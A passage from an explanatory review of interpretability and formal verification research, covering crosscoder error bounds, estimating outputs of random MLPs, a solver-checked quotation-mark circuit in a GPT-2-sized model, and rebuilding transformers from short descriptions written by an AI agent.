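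*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how the same thing happens from layer to layer. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of several layers from one shared set of latents. The paper outlines how to turn any crosscoder into a proof automatically, so that nobody has to write a new one for each model. The error at each layer satisfies

error at layer l ≤ K × (error at layer l − 1) + new error

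where K is the most that the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. With K = 3 and a new error of 0.1 at each layer, the bound grows from 0.1 to 0.4, 1.3, 4.0 and 12.1 over five layers. Real errors would rarely point in the direction that every layer stretches most, but the proof can't assume that they don't.

As a result, these bounds are useless for a whole model, though not within a single MLP layer. One source of new error is that several latents usually affect the same neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid this overlap helped. On a small story-writing model, keeping only the strongest latent at each neuron then preserved about 60 percent of one MLP layer's performance, compared with 10 percent for an ordinary crosscoder.

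Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors fail to build up in real networks. They suggested replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of typical behaviour. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) at the Alignment Research Center took this approach in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They calculate a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any examples. For instance, if a neuron's total input follows a standard bell curve, its average ReLU output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The method calculates means, variances and more complicated statistics layer by layer in this way.

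On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. However, these networks had random weights. The result for a particular network is also an estimate, so it can't rule out a larger error.

### Building a circuit that a solver can check

Another approach is to change the network until a proof becomes easy. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, did this for a language model the size of GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing between a single and a double closing quotation mark. The proof uses a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once.

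Somani made several changes to the usual design:

- The model uses an alternative to softmax that is made of straight-line pieces, as ReLU is, and a variant of ReLU in its MLPs.
- Further training removed the normalisation steps, with almost no increase in prediction loss.
- Short programs replaced two attention heads' choice of where to attend. They use only the identities and positions of tokens.
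- Final training adjusted only what the program heads copy to the output, and left all other weights fixed.

The final circuit has three connections, which run from the token embeddings to the first MLP, from there to one program head, and from that head to the output. Somani proved four properties of the circuit for 1,280 fixed prompts. It always chooses the same mark as a simple reference program, and changing irrelevant parts of a prompt doesn't affect its choice. Removing any of the three connections changes the answer on 640 prompts. The choice stays the same even if every number in the final residual stream changes by up to 0.01.

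Running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would be enough to check its answers, but only a proof can cover the infinitely many possible changes to the residual stream. The proof is simple because the output scores are linear at that point. Suppose there are two coordinates and the output weights for the two marks differ by 3 in one and −1 in the other. Changes of up to 0.01 to each coordinate can then reduce one mark's lead over the other by at most 0.01 × (3 + 1) = 0.04. A lead of 0.06 would stay positive under any changes smaller than 0.06/4 = 0.015, which is close to the smallest limit Somani found for any prompt.

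The proof covers only the prompts in the set, and the solver found an input outside the set for which the claim fails. The proof also does not show how the original model chose its quotation marks. Somani looked for circuits in the model before installing the programs. The best sparse circuit for quotation marks failed on one of 512 new prompts. For the very similar task of closing brackets, the only circuit with no errors kept all 144 heads.

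The model doesn't depend much on the circuit. With both program heads removed, it still chose the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, because the original model already had another way to do the task. Somani's method prevents the final training from creating a new way to bypass the circuit, but it does not remove the existing one.

### Rebuilding a model from 200 words

A description in ordinary language is too vague for a solver, but we can test whether it is enough to rebuild the model. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*. An AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote code that set a transformer's weights without training. The agent then described the best model for each task in at most 200 words, and a fresh session rebuilt it from that description and the task instructions.

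On 13 tasks with exact rules, such as sorting and multiplication, every model rebuilt from a description was right on all 2,000 hidden examples. Accuracy alone is weak evidence, because the agent that rebuilt the models had already solved all 13 tasks without a description. Size is more informative, because the models rebuilt from descriptions had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, compared with 2,043 times for those rebuilt without them. The descriptions therefore conveyed a good deal about how the originals worked.

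On four language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, the rebuilt models were about 1.4 points less accurate than the originals. Their predictions correlated with the originals' predictions at 0.74 on average, compared with 0.51 without a description.

Rebuilding a model from its description is a demanding test, because a vague or wrong description should produce a noticeably different model. But the session that rebuilds the model can fill gaps with knowledge that isn't in the description, and two models can agree on every test example while computing the answer differently. If a model makes no errors on 2,000 random examples, its error rate is probably below 0.15 percent, but it could still fail on rare inputs.

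The model for greatest common divisors shows how such a test differs from a proof. It replaces a pair of numbers (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)) and repeats this 1,000 times. Starting from (12, 8), it produces (4, 8), (4, 4), (0, 4) and (4, 0), and the answer is 4. The hidden examples contained only numbers of up to three digits. Under this rule, 999 and 1 need exactly 1,000 steps, while 2,000 and 1 would only reach (1,000, 1). An accurate description can therefore be the starting point for a proof, but someone still has to show that the weights follow the rule on every input.

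Mehta and colleagues' agent also had instructions to make these models easy to understand. We can't tell from their success whether 200 words could describe a network that learned its weights through training.
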